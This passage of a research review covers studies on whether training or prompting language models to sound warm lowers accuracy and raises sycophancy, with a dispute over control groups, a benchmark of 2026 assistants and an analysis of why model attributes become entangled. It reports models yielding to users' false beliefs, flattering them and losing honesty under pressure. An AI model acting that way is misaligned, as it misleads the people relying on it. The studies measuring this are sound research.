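A change of tone can also affect whether an answer is true. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style with the same content. They trained the models on these replies, then tested them with questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

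Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The increase was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **General ability.** Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed about the same, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
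- **Safety training.** The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.
- **Length.** Warm replies were shorter, at 734 characters against 877. Adjusting for length left an increase in errors of 7.0 points.
- **Fine-tuning itself.** The researchers trained other copies on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates changed by amounts between a rise of 3 points and a fall of 13.
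- **Method.** Asking for warmth in a system prompt, without any training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by less and less consistently.

The cold training is the most important control because it used the same questions and procedure as the warm training. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the study, applied it to Qwen 32B and Llama 70B. The 2026 version added GPT-4o. Cold models made fewer errors than warm ones in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of them. The researchers acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

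### A dispute over the control group

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison also needs models trained on the conversations with their original replies. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on original and warm replies. Both kinds of training did damage. The table averages the change in accuracy over the tests of facts, common falsehoods and medicine that the two studies share:

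| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Across the models, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after fine-tuning on the original replies and 5.9 points after fine-tuning on the warm ones. So nearly all the loss in these small models came from fine-tuning on text unlike the test questions.

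That explanation fits Ibrahim and colleagues' results less well, since their cold models trained on the same conversations and lost little or no accuracy. But they ran the cold control only on larger models and with about a tenth as many conversations. Their smallest model, Llama 8B, was the only one that lost general knowledge, so fine-tuning may harm small models more. Training one large model on the original, warm and cold versions of the same conversations would settle much of the dispute.

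Shi and colleagues can't rule out that warmth increases sycophancy. On their test, the three models resisted the user's view only 4% to 6% of the time before any training, so there was almost no room for warmth to make them worse.

They also built a second dataset of 4,803 examples from the training portions of datasets related to their tests. Training on warm replies to these examples changed the three accuracy scores by at most 3 points in any model. But there was no version with neutral replies, so training on similar questions may have hidden a loss of accuracy from warmth. Honesty, measured by whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three models. Another version used warm replies only for emotional support and firmer or plainer ones elsewhere. It scored higher on honesty than the warm version in every model.

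Shi and colleagues also tested four system prompts that asked for increasing degrees of warmth. GPT-4o mini's score on math problems fell steadily from 91.5% to 84.6%. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional messages kept the score within about a point of the starting value. But Llama 3.1 8B's math score rose from 39% to 65% with a long prompt asking for warmth everywhere, perhaps because the detailed instructions helped it reason. A drop in math scores found at one level of warmth in one model may therefore be absent in another.

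### Models released in 2026

None of the models in these studies came out after 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of Chang and colleagues' graded requests on newer ones. The closest test, by Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) in *FIGS*, examined eight current assistants, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A simulated user held a five-message conversation with each assistant and pressed it to agree, flatter or approve of a plan. A language model then judged separately whether the assistant gave in without good reason and whether it responded properly to the feelings and circumstances the user had shared.

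| Assistant | System prompt | Failed by giving in | Failed by being cold or dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard | 64.4% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy first | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accuracy and warmth | 8.2% | At most 0.9% |

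Asking for accuracy made all eight assistants colder, five of them significantly. The accuracy prompt also asked for a neutral tone, which could explain part of the effect. But on a smaller set of conversations, a three-sentence prompt about accuracy also made three of four assistants colder, and a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder.

Naming both goals in the prompt removed the coldness and kept more than half of the reduction in sycophancy. So the side effect is not inevitable, and users may often avoid it by naming the attribute they want to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned the combined prompt by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. They also asked for accuracy at only one strength, so their results don't show whether current models can become slightly more frank without becoming colder.

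### Four causes of entanglement

Two attributes can change together for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The attributes might be correlated in the training data, which might, for example, contain little formal text that is easy to read. The measures might overlap, so that one change to the text raises both scores. The model might represent both attributes along a shared internal direction. Or the goals might conflict, so that no output could satisfy both.

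| Possible cause | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping measures | Score the same outputs in another way, for example by asking readers | The side effect disappears, although the text is the same |
| Conflict between the goals | Look for an output that meets both targets, by sampling many or asking skilled writers | A thorough search finds none |
| Correlated training data | Train two copies of a model, one on the usual data and one with every combination of levels equally common | The side effect is smaller in the second copy |
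| Shared internal directions | Remove the part of one attribute's direction that overlaps with the other's | The side effect shrinks, but the requested change remains |

Rescoring is the easiest test to run because it needs no new outputs. Overlapping measures are a particular risk in studies of personality. In *SAC*, Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) set each of 16 traits to different levels in GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had the models answer questions about all 16. Raising warmth lowered reserve and distrust, and raising gregariousness lowered introversion. Chittem and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have absorbed the structure of human personality. But gregariousness and introversion are close to opposites by definition, so consistent answers would have to change this way. The researchers also told the models in the prompt that adjusting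 one trait might affect others.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes in the training data for the conflict between warmth and accuracy. People often soften the truth to be kind, and the raters who compare chatbot replies may reward warmth over correctness. The balanced data in the third test would include many warm replies that correct the user, as a skilled therapist might. Shi and colleagues' adaptive replies don't provide this test because they vary tone by subject instead of combining warmth with correction.

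Steering vectors provide evidence for shared directions. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy, eagerness to use tools, and deference. The vectors for those three traits had similar effects, making the agent ask the user for help less often and act on its own more. According to the paper's subtitle, the vectors reveal one axis of agency instead of five traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) extends this kind of measurement to about 50 behaviors in each of three models. It steers one behavior at a time and records the slope of every other behavior's score, producing a full table of side effects.

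Such a table doesn't show why two directions overlap. A model may learn overlapping directions for formality and difficulty because formal writing in its training text is usually difficult, so the third and fourth tests can both come out positive. Separate directions don't guarantee separate control either, as Kang and colleagues found when they combined nearly perpendicular vectors for conciseness and language.

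A single successful output shows that two targets are compatible, whereas a failed search might only mean that the search was too short. The Reddit rewrite became more formal and slightly easier to read, so those two targets are compatible for that text. Other requests conflict. A 20-word reply can't name 30 drugs that a patient should avoid, however well the model is trained, so a user who wants a shorter reply has to accept a less complete list.
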